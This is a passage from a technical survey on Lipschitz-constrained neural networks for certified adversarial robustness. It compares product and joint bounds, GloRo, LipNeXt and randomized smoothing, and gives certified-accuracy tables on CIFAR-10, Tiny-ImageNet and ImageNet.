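| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the product bound of the ordinary network was 12 million, with a mean local constant of 96.2.

The Tiny-ImageNet network has ten weight layers. Spread evenly over them, a looseness factor of 61,000 is about 3 per layer, and a factor of 2.1 is about 1.08 per layer. At that depth, small mismatches between layers are enough to make the product bound useless, and GloRo training removed nearly all of the mismatch.

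The remaining looseness grows from digits to CIFAR-10 to Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues suggest two reasons besides a real loss of tightness. The search for a lower bound is harder when the inputs have more dimensions, so some of the looseness may be in the lower bound. They also ran fewer rounds of power iteration in training on the larger datasets to save time, and more rounds might tighten the bounds.

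The global-to-local ratios are larger than those Tsuzuku and colleagues found. For the ordinary digit classifier, the ratio is $140/17.1$, or about 8, and GloRo training lowered it to 2.4. On Tiny-ImageNet it fell only from 9 to 7. GloRo training made the product a good estimate of the global constant, but on Tiny-ImageNet the global constant is still several times larger than the slope near a typical image. Part of this gap arises because the global figure is a maximum and the local one is an average.

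### A tighter bound and a smoother network

The product bound can fall because the network gets smoother or because the bound gets closer to the true global constant. The looseness factor is the product bound divided by the global constant found by search. For the digit classifier, the product bound fell 23,000-fold, with the constant falling 74-fold and the looseness factor about 320-fold. On Tiny-ImageNet, the bound fell 1.8 million-fold, with the constant falling 61-fold and the looseness factor 29,000-fold. On both datasets, the tightening contributed more.

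Even the factors of 74 and 61 may overstate how much smoother the networks became, since part of each may reflect only the scale of the logits. The looseness factor does not depend on that scale, because rescaling the last layer multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same number.

Accuracy under attack does not depend on the scale of the logits either, and it shows that the networks did become more robust. Leino and colleagues attacked them with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within the allowed radius. On digits at a radius of 1.58, the ordinary network classified 45.4% of the attacked images correctly, and the GloRo network 81.9%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, accuracy under attack rose from 31.9% to 69.2%.

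A tight bound does not guarantee high certified accuracy. Leino and colleagues also trained GloRo networks with ReLU instead of MaxMin. On digits, the ReLU network had a product bound of 3.2 and a searched constant of 3.0, so its looseness factor was below 1.1, against 1.2 for the MaxMin network. But its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58 was only 50% to 52%, depending on the loss, compared with 62.8% for the MaxMin network. Brau and colleagues point out that even a linear classifier, whose certificates are exact, has tiny certificates if its margins are small.

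### Where the looseness comes from

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, look at what makes the product loose and argue that a suitable architecture can reduce the looseness and that training can remove it. They cite earlier measurements in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than $10^{20}$. Their simplest example has a neuron that never activates:

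$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

The product bound is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always zero and the true constant is 0. In an ordinary network, such a pair of large weights has no effect on the output, so the classification loss alone does not penalize it. A loss that contains the product bound does, because shrinking the two weights lowers the bound without changing any margin.

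The tightness of the bound also depends on the offsets that layers add to their outputs. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ has a product bound of 2 for every $b$, but its true constant is 0 when $b=0$, because the two terms cancel, and 1 otherwise. A bound that uses only the weight matrices must hold for every choice of offsets. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a layer of $d$ ReLU units between one input and one output, some weights give a bound proportional to $d$ while the true constant can be anywhere from 0 to the order of $d$, depending only on the offsets.

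The third cause is the scaling freedom of ReLU, which the first section used to halve the product bound of a two-layer network without changing its function. Kuang and colleagues rescaled the units of a real digit classifier with three layers and 100 units in each hidden layer. Its product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling took 31 seconds and lowered the bound to 21.94. A method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, took 4 minutes and 46 seconds and reached 17.88. Rescaling alone gave more than half of that improvement. Since 17.88 is itself an upper bound, the looseness factor of the original network was at least about 1.5.

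Kuang and colleagues' own remedy is an activation that maps each value $x$ to the pair $(\cos x,\ \sin x)$. Its derivative, $(-\sin x,\ \cos x)$, has length 1 everywhere, so no unit can go dead. The layers also need no offsets, because $\sin(x+b)$ is a weighted sum of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, so the next layer's weights can absorb $b$. They trained classifiers with this activation under a limit on the product bound. For most of the limits they tried, these networks reached a lower training cross-entropy than networks built with four other, more elaborate methods, including the AOL and CPL layers from the previous section. Training loss at a fixed Lipschitz constant is related to certified accuracy but is not the same.

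### Joint bounds

Instead of training the network to fit the product bound, one can use a bound that takes neighbouring layers together. Fazlyab and colleagues start from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac12|z|$. It splits a two-layer network into a linear part and a part with an absolute value:

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)=\tfrac12\,W_2W_1x+\tfrac12\,W_2\,|W_1x|.$$

The absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the constant of the whole network is at most

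$$\tfrac12\,\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

The joint bound is never more than the product bound, because $\|W_2W_1\|\le\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|$. For the two-layer example from the first section, $W_2W_1$ has a norm of 3 and the product bound is 6, so the joint bound is 4.5. The true constant is 3, and the semidefinite method finds it exactly. For the ReLU network that computes $|x|$, the product bound is 2, but the two matrices multiply to zero, so the joint bound is 1, which is the exact constant. The difficulty that ReLU networks have with the absolute value therefore comes partly from the product bound.

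For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues apply the split at every activation. This requires a number of norms that grows with the square of the depth, though they compute many of them in parallel. Each activation layer can lower the bound by at most a factor of 2. They trained networks with this bound in the loss and then compared it with the product bound on the same networks. The table gives the average constant that each method assigns to a pair of classes:

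| Bound | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt2\,\times$ product bound | 2,760 | 139.8 | 2,057 |
| $\sqrt2\,\times$ joint bound | 420 | 23.4 | 60.4 |
| Joint bound computed for each pair | 64.1 | 11.3 | 9.5 |

On these networks, the joint bound is 6 to 34 times smaller than the product bound, and computing it separately for each pair of classes tightens it by another factor of 2 to 6. At a radius of 1.58 on digits, the product bound certified barely 1% of the images. But these networks were not trained to keep the product bound small, since the loss did not contain it. GloRo networks are trained with the product bound in the loss, and their looseness factors are between 1.2 and 2.1, so a joint bound could be at most about 2 times smaller on them. Training appears to tighten whichever bound is in the loss.

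The choice of bound still made a difference with ReLU. On digits at 1.58, ReLU networks of the same architecture certified 50% to 52% with GloRo and 63.4% with the joint bound. The GloRo network with MaxMin certified 62.8%, so changing the activation helped about as much as changing the bound. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound.

Another result supports joint bounds less than it seems to. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) write that their method tightens the Lipschitz bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58. The first number is for a GloRo network with 77% accuracy, and the second is for a network trained separately with their own penalty, which had 83%. Their bound is also a product of layer norms. They derive it from a theorem that the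 semidefinite problem splits into one problem per layer and has the product of the norms as its solution. The theorem cannot be true in general, because in the two-layer example the semidefinite bound is 3 and the product is 6.

The result is therefore a network with a smaller product, not a tighter bound for a given network. The table omits margins and certified accuracy, so it does not show whether the certified radii grew. The original GloRo network on CIFAR-10 also had 77.0% accuracy, with a product bound of 15.8, but it used a different architecture.

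For networks built from layers with a norm of at most 1, the evidence on tightness is mostly indirect. Hu and colleagues write in the LipNeXt paper that AOL, CPL and SLL layers may be far from orthogonal at the start of training but end up nearly orthogonal in experiments. That removes most of the mismatch between neighbouring layers, but activations and layers that reduce the dimension still shorten vectors, so near-orthogonality alone does not give a looseness factor of 1.

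### Global and local constants

A tight global bound can still be much larger than the slope near a given image, so several groups have trained networks with local bounds. But a local bound must be recomputed for every new image, and in training it takes additional memory for every image in the batch. Kuang and colleagues add that the usual way of bounding local constants, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take, becomes uninformative when the region around the image is large.

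Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, a classifier gives up nothing by using a global constant. Suppose that a two-class classifier $f$ has a finite set of points $S$, and that local constants certify every point in $S$ at a radius of $\varepsilon$. Then there is another function $g$ that makes the same predictions on $S$ and whose global constant certifies all the same points at $\varepsilon$. The construction goes as follows:

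1. Two points of $S$ with different predictions must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, or their midpoint would need both classes.
2. Assign every input to its nearest point in $S$. This divides the space into cells. Let $B$ be the set of walls between cells whose points have different predictions.
3. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to $B$, and set $g(x)=\pm d(x)/\varepsilon$, with the sign that $f$ gives the nearest point in $S$.
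4. The global constant of $g$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$. Between two inputs on the same side, the distance to $B$ cannot change by more than the distance between them. Between two inputs on opposite sides, the straight line crosses $B$, so their distances to $B$ add up to at most the length of the line.
5. A point on a wall is equally far from the two points of $S$ on either side, which are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so it is more than $\varepsilon$ from both. All other points of $S$ are at least as far away. Hence $|g|>1$ at every point in $S$, and dividing by the constant $1/\varepsilon$ gives a certified radius greater than $\varepsilon$.

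(The printed proof has $\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$ in the last step, which would only give half the radius, but the bound from the first step repairs it.)

For example, take one point at 0 and another at 10 on the real line, with $\varepsilon=1$. Let $f$ be $-1$ up to 4.9 and $1$ from 5.1, and linear in between. Near both points $f$ is flat, so its local constant is 0 and the local certificate at $\varepsilon$ holds trivially. Its global constant is 10, which gives a radius of 0.1. The steep step in $f$ isn't needed to classify the two points, and the construction replaces $f$ with $g(x)=x-5$, which has a constant of 1 and certifies a radius of 5 at both.

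*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) extends the result from finite sets to whole decision boundaries. For any boundary that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce, some function with the same boundary has a tight global certificate everywhere. The signed distance to the boundary is such a function, and its certificate equals the length of the shortest successful perturbation. Brau and colleagues call classifiers of this kind signed distance classifiers. A ReLU or MaxMin network can usually only approximate one, because the network is piecewise linear and the points at a fixed distance from a corner in the boundary form an arc.

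The theorem guarantees that $g$ exists, but not that training will find it. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a network that computes $g$ might have a product bound too loose to certify anything. The boundary of $g$ is also the one a nearest-neighbour classifier would draw from the points in $S$, so $g$ may classify new images badly if $S$ is the training set. If $S$ is the test set, building $g$ requires the test images.

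In practice, local bounds have brought modest gains. Fazlyab and colleagues list results for a method by Huang and colleagues that trains with local bounds and MaxMin activations, which certified 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 58.4% and 22.4% for GloRo. The local constants found by search for the GloRo networks are three to seven times smaller than the global ones, which would suggest larger gains. The gains are probably smaller because a method needs an upper bound on the local constant, and that bound can also be loose.

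### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The test images that lie between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are undecided. No attack has changed their classification, and no certificate rules out that one could. The table gives both figures in percent, at a radius of 1.58 for digits and 0.141 for the other two datasets:

| Dataset | Training | Under attack | Certified | Undecided |
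|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 45.4 | 0.0 | 45.4 |
| Digits | Lipschitz-margin | 53.6 | 40.6 | 13.0 |
| Digits | GloRo | 81.9 | 62.8 | 19.1 |
| Digits | Joint bound | 88.0 | 63.4 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 31.9 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-margin | 58.3 | 38.1 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 69.2 | 58.4 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley layers | 67.6 | 59.1 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Joint bound | 72.3 | 64.2 | 8.1 |
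| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 19.4 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 32.3 | 22.4 | 9.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Joint bound | 23.0 | 18.0 | 5.0 |

The joint-bound rows come from Fazlyab and colleagues and the others from Leino and colleagues, who took the Lipschitz-margin and Cayley figures from earlier papers. The papers use different attack settings and architectures, so a gap of a few points between methods means little. A stronger attack would lower the accuracy under attack and shrink the undecided share, even if no bound changed.

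The undecided share also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.3 on digits, GloRo reached 97.8% accuracy under attack and 95.7% certified accuracy, leaving 2.1% of the images undecided, compared with 19.1% at 1.58. A certificate that is 20% too short fails to certify an image only if its true radius is just above the threshold. Most digits have true radii well above 0.3, but many have radii close to 1.58.

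For CIFAR-10, the constants that Leino and colleagues measured allow a rough split of the 10.8 undecided percentage points. They calculate that replacing the product bound of 15.8 with 11.0, the global constant they found by search, would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. This would not be a valid certificate, because 11.0 is only a lower bound on the true constant. It does imply that a perfect global bound could certify at most about 64% for this network, if one constant has to serve all pairs of classes. The remaining five points or so come from the difference between global and local slopes, margins that shrink more slowly than the local constant allows, and perturbations that the attack missed.

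Certificates for networks that label every pixel of an image have an additional source of slack. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) bounds how many pixels an attack of length $\varepsilon$ can relabel. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, the attack moves the output over all pixels together by at most $L\varepsilon$. It can therefore relabel a set of pixels only if the squares of their certified radii sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The paper sorts the pixels by radius and counts how many, starting from the smallest, stay within that limit. For example, with radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and an attack of length 0.25, the limit is 0.0625. The squares of the first three radii sum to 0.06, and adding the fourth would exceed the limit, so the attack can relabel at most three pixels.

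This count assumes that an attacker can push the output in any direction. Massena and colleagues call it pessimistic because many output changes of length $L\varepsilon$ do not correspond to any input change of length $\varepsilon$. It would be pessimistic even if $L$ were exactly the network's Lipschitz constant.

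## How much accuracy can be certified

Training with the product bound in the loss brings that bound to within about a factor of two of the true Lipschitz constant. Once the bound is this tight, certified accuracy depends mainly on how well a network can fit its data with small layer norms. For networks certified by their layer norms, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smallest standard radius has risen from 38% with Lipschitz-margin training to 82% in 2026. On ImageNet it has reached 41%, but randomized smoothing does better.

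### What the standard radii allow

Most papers report certified accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424 in decimals. Work on smoothing often uses a radius of 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 on this scale, and image files usually store them in 255 steps, so a radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps in one colour value of one pixel. An attacker can also spread the change over the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ImageNet photograph cropped to 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The table gives the change in steps:

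| Radius | All in one value | Spread over a CIFAR-10 image | Spread over an ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | 36 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.282 | 72 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.424 | 108 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 255 | 4.6 | 0.66 |

Brau and colleagues plot the margin around a single CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Hardly anyone would notice a change that small spread across the image, but it is enough to change the network's prediction. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

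A perturbation of size 0.141, spread evenly over the input values, changes each value one-seventh as much on an ImageNet photograph as on a CIFAR-10 image, so the same radius is not equivalent on the two datasets.

Comparing figures for different norms is worse. Papers that limit the change to each pixel value also write their radii as fractions of 255, but their 8/255 is not a tighter limit than a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Each allows perturbations that the other rules out. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, twelve times 36/255. Changing a single value by 36/255 stays within the Euclidean radius but exceeds the limit of 8/255.

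### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy in percent, with sizes in millions of parameters. Generated images are extra training pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator:

| Network | Size | Generated images | Clean | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin training (2018) | – | no | 63.1 | 38.1 | – | – |
| GloRo (2021) | 2 | no | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
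| Cayley layers (2021) | 21 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC layers (2021) | 27 | no | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL layers (2022) | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CPL layers (2022) | 236 | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL layers (2023) | 236 | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| Joint bound (2023) | 2 | no | 74.8 | 64.2 | – | – |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
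| BRONet (2025) | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet | 83 | yes | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The first two rows come from Leino and colleagues, who took the Lipschitz-margin figures from earlier work. The joint-bound row comes from Fazlyab and colleagues. The rest come from the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues, which reprints many of them.

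The ranking of networks depends on the radius. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy of any network since 2021, but at a radius of 0.424 it certifies more images than any other network trained without generated images, including LipNeXt. A network that gives up some clean accuracy for wider margins will rank low at 0.141 and high at 0.424. A paper that reports only one radius can therefore make its method look better than it is.

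Small differences in certified accuracy between papers mean little. The original paper on EMMA (the margin loss with a separate target for each rival class) reports 30.0% for LiResNet on Tiny-ImageNet at radius 0.141, while the LipNeXt paper lists 26.2% for a network of that name. This 3.8-point gap is as large as many of the improvements reported for new methods.

### Datasets with more classes

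Certified accuracy falls quickly as the number of classes grows. The radius is 0.141 except in the last two rows, where it is 1:

| Dataset | Network | Size (millions) | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236 | no | 47.8 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | no | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 | no | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 |
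| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 5 | no | 35.5 | 22.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1,100 | no | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 | no | 41.2 | 29.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 | no | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2,000 | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |
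| ImageNet, radius 1 | LiResNet | 51 | no | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet, radius 1 | LipNeXt | 2,000 | no | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two ImageNet radii, each with a maximum training radius of 1.5 times the test radius. Training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%, so no single network in the table performs well at both radii.

LipNeXt's 55.2% on CIFAR-100 looks odd. The same network certifies 39.2% at radius 0.282 and 28.3% at 0.424, so it loses 16 points between the first two radii, while the networks it is compared with never lose more than 12.5 points per step. I would rely more on the 256-million-parameter version, which certifies 51.2% with generated images and loses accuracy more evenly.

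### What produced the gains

Until 2023, making networks larger raised certified accuracy only slightly. Across three increasing sizes of the AOL network, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141 went from 62.0% to 63.8% to 64.0%. SLL gained about two points between its smallest and largest versions. The joint-bound network of Fazlyab and colleagues, with about 2 million parameters, matched CPL and AOL networks that were 60 to 100 times larger. On Tiny-ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters reached 32.0% certified accuracy, higher than an SLL network with 1.1 billion.

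The choice of norm-preserving layer also matters less than the original papers suggest. Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% in the older, smaller network. Generated images account for about 8 points of LiResNet's accuracy. If they helped Cayley layers equally, the larger network and better training added another 8.

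At equal size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at radius 0.141 and 3.4 points higher at radius 0.424. Most of its individual design choices add about a point or less. Certified accuracy at radius 0.141 fell from 73.2% to between 72.1% and 72.4% when Hu and colleagues left out any one of the learned position values, the averaging of weights, or the return to exactly orthogonal matrices after each epoch. Replacing the partial absolute value with MaxMin lowered it by half a point.

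The loss functions' contribution is harder to measure, because GloRo, which beat Lipschitz-margin training by 20 points on CIFAR-10, also used a different network. On fixed architectures, EMMA added at most about one point, and logit annealing added up to two on ImageNet.

### Generated training images

The largest single gain in the CIFAR-10 table comes from adding generated images to the training data. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at a radius of 0.141, 10.2 at 0.282 and 12.0 at 0.424. The gain grows with the radius, as one would expect if the extra images mainly help the network keep wide margins on unseen images.

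Brau and colleagues cite two studies of how certified accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Altstidl and colleagues found in 2024 that it kept rising with the number of generated images. In 2025, Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows logarithmically with the size of the training set, and that doubling the set adds about 5%.

At five points per doubling of the training set, each further five-point gain takes as many new images as the set already contains. That rate looks optimistic for generated images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Lai and colleagues added four million, which is a little over six doublings. The rate predicts a gain of more than 30 points, but the gains were 8 to 12. Generated images may improve a network less than new photographs would, or accuracy may grow more slowly than logarithmically at this scale.

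Adversarial training, which gives no certificates, has gone much further down this road. According to Brau and colleagues, the leading CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. The scaling law fitted in the same work predicts a plateau near 90%, and getting there would take about a billion times more computation. (That 74% is not comparable with the certified figures above.)

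On ImageNet, training on generated images can substitute for a larger model. It raised the certified accuracy of BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, from 37.6% to 40.7%, while LipNeXt needed two billion parameters to reach 41.2% without generated images. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet result that combines generated images with a model that large.

### Does underfitting end with scale?

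A network underfits when it cannot fit even its training data well. This problem came up in earlier sections with large target radii and with many classes, and critics of Lipschitz networks often cite it. LipNeXt is the best test so far of whether making networks larger solves it.

On CIFAR-10, enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 3.5 points and its certified accuracy at radius 0.141 by 2 points, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.424 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Beyond that size, Hu and colleagues saw clean accuracy continue to rise while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network holds its margins on training images but not on new ones. Adding generated images to the training data fixed the problem, and the 512-million-parameter network then improved at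 every radius.

ImageNet has over a million training images, and there size still helps. To measure how much, Hu and colleagues trained networks of 32 layers on 400 of the 1,000 classes, at a radius of 1. Each row of the table has about twice as many parameters as the row above it:

| Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
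| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing at a billion parameters. Clean accuracy rose faster, by 2.3 to 3.2 points. Adding layers helped less. At a fixed width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, then levelled off at 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

Certified accuracy no longer stops improving as networks grow, as it did with earlier architectures, but the gains are small. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at a radius of 0.141 and by 1.3 points at a radius of 1. If each doubling kept adding 0.9 points at 0.141, reaching 50% there would take about ten more doublings, or some two trillion parameters. Better data or a better architecture would presumably reach it with fewer.

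### The price in clean accuracy

The fairest comparison uses the same architecture with and without the constraint. On CIFAR-10, the small network of Leino and colleagues scored 85.7% with ordinary training and 77.0% with GloRo. Fazlyab and colleagues saw a larger drop with their joint bound, from 87.5% to 74.8%. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by 0.2 points for a radius of 0.3 and by 2 points for a radius of 1.58, so the drop grows with the radius. On Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo barely lowered accuracy, from 35.9% to 35.5%, but the ordinary network was already poor.

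Comparisons on small networks understate the accuracy lost to Lipschitz constraints, because ordinary training benefits so much from better architectures. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary 28-layer residual network in the Parseval experiments scored 95.6%. The best Lipschitz network trained without generated images has 256 million parameters and scores 85.0%, about 10 points less. With 512 million parameters and generated images, the gap narrows to about 3 points. On ImageNet, ordinary networks with about 25 million parameters reach roughly 76%, compared with 57.0% for LipNeXt with two billion.

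### Convex relaxations and local bounds

Deterministic certificates can come from convex relaxation or local Lipschitz bounds as well as from layer norms. Convex relaxation encloses the possible inputs and outputs of each ReLU in a convex region, then bounds the smallest margin that any perturbed image could produce. Wong and Kolter developed it into a training method, and Lee and colleagues used local Lipschitz bounds for training in 2020.

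Leino and colleagues compared both with GloRo on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. Training times below are the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs, and the last column is the time needed to certify all 10,000 test images:

| Method | Clean | Certified | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| GloRo | 77.0 | 58.4 | 1.5 hours | 0.4 seconds |
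| Local bounds | 65.7 | 51.3 | 2.6 hours | 5.8 seconds |
| Convex relaxation | 60.1 | 50.9 | 8.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1 | 64.2 | as ordinary | 10.2 hours |

GloRo was more accurate than both deterministic methods it was compared with, and it needed fewer computing resources for training and certification. Convex relaxation ran on a different graphics card, so its times are only roughly comparable. It needed 1,438 megabytes per image for certification, compared with 1.8 for GloRo, and it ran out of memory on Tiny-ImageNet.

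The accuracy gap was smaller in other tests. On digits at a radius of 0.3, convex relaxation certified 94.0% and GloRo 95.7%. Part of GloRo's advantage comes from MaxMin, since the other two methods are designed for ReLU. With ReLU, GloRo only matches or slightly beats them. Local bounds combined with MaxMin did slightly better than GloRo, but not by enough to justify the extra computation, and the layer-norm networks have since done much better.

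### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing is GloRo's stronger competitor. Leino and colleagues write that it typically certifies more accuracy than GloRo, although each method leads in two of the four comparisons in their table. Smoothing was ahead on CIFAR-10, by 64.2% to 58.4%, and on MNIST at radius 0.3, by 97.4% to 95.7%. GloRo was ahead on MNIST at radius 1.58, by 62.8% to 59.1%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, by 22.4% to 16.9%.

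Networks certified by layer norms have since passed that smoothing result on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, where LipNeXt reaches 73.2% even without generated images. They do less well against smoothing at larger radii. For a radius of 0.5, Leino and colleagues list 49% for basic smoothing, 59% for a variant that trains for a large certified radius, and 63% for one that adds adversarial training, all from 2020 or earlier. The best layer-norm network reaches 55.8%, with generated images, at the easier radius of 0.424.

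The difference is clearer on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2026, LipNeXt certified 41.2% at 0.141 and 22.4% at 1. Hu and colleagues report that smoothing has improved further since researchers began using diffusion models to remove the noise before classification.

The disadvantages of smoothing are the computation it requires and the kind of guarantee it gives. Certifying 10,000 small images takes ten hours for a classifier with some 2 million parameters. A Lipschitz network with two billion parameters takes far longer per pass, but it needs one pass per image instead of tens of thousands. Hu and colleagues point out that the computing time has confined most evaluations of smoothing to at most 1,000 test images. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

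Smoothing's usual error rate of 0.1% per image also allows for about ten wrong certificates among 10,000 images. Leino and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, argue that this is unacceptable where safety or security is at stake. Their argument depends on the deterministic certificates being free of errors.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) mentions a recent method that combines Lipschitz networks with smoothing.

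### Perturbations bounded per pixel

Every certificate so far in this section covers perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Zhang and colleagues consider a limit on the change to each pixel value more realistic, and the product of layer norms does badly under that limit.

Dividing the radius of a Euclidean certificate by the square root of the number of input values gives a per-pixel certificate. For CIFAR-10 that square root is 55.4, so a network would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74 to cover the common per-pixel benchmark of 8/255. This is more than four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table.

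The other option is to use the per-pixel norm throughout, so that each layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail on very simple data. Suppose an input consists of $d$ zeros and ones, and its label is positive if at least one entry is 1. Consider a linear score $w\cdot x+b$ whose absolute weights sum to at most 1, so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. To certify a radius $r$ everywhere:

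1. The all-zero input needs a score of at most $-r$.
2. The input whose only 1 is in position $i$ needs a score of at least $r$.
3. These two scores differ by $w_i$, so every weight must be at least $2r$.
4. The $d$ weights sum to at most 1, so $2rd\le1$ and $r\le 1/(2d)$.

Zhang and colleagues show that, on a suitable dataset of this kind, no network, however deep, can certify a radius above $1/(2d)$ if its layers have norm at most 1 and its activations act on each value separately. For 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006. A nearest-neighbour classifier certifies a radius of 0.5 on the same data, because any two different inputs differ by 1 in at least one entry.

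Sorting activations avoid the limit in principle, but MaxMin networks of trainable depth have not done well. On handwritten digits with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, the sorting network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had only trivial certified accuracy.

In the SortNet architecture, each neuron adds an offset to each input, takes absolute values, sorts the results and computes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, so the weights follow a fixed pattern, $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$ for the $i$-th largest value. Training can then avoid sorting by zeroing each value at random with probability $\rho$ and taking the maximum, which equals the weighted sum on average. For the values 3, 2 and 1 with $\rho=0.5$, the weighted sum and the average maximum are both 2.125.

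SortNet certified 93.40% of digits at a perturbation radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it certified 56.94% of images at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255, typically three to six percentage points more than convex relaxations, and it trained several times faster. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it certified 9.54%, the best result at the time.

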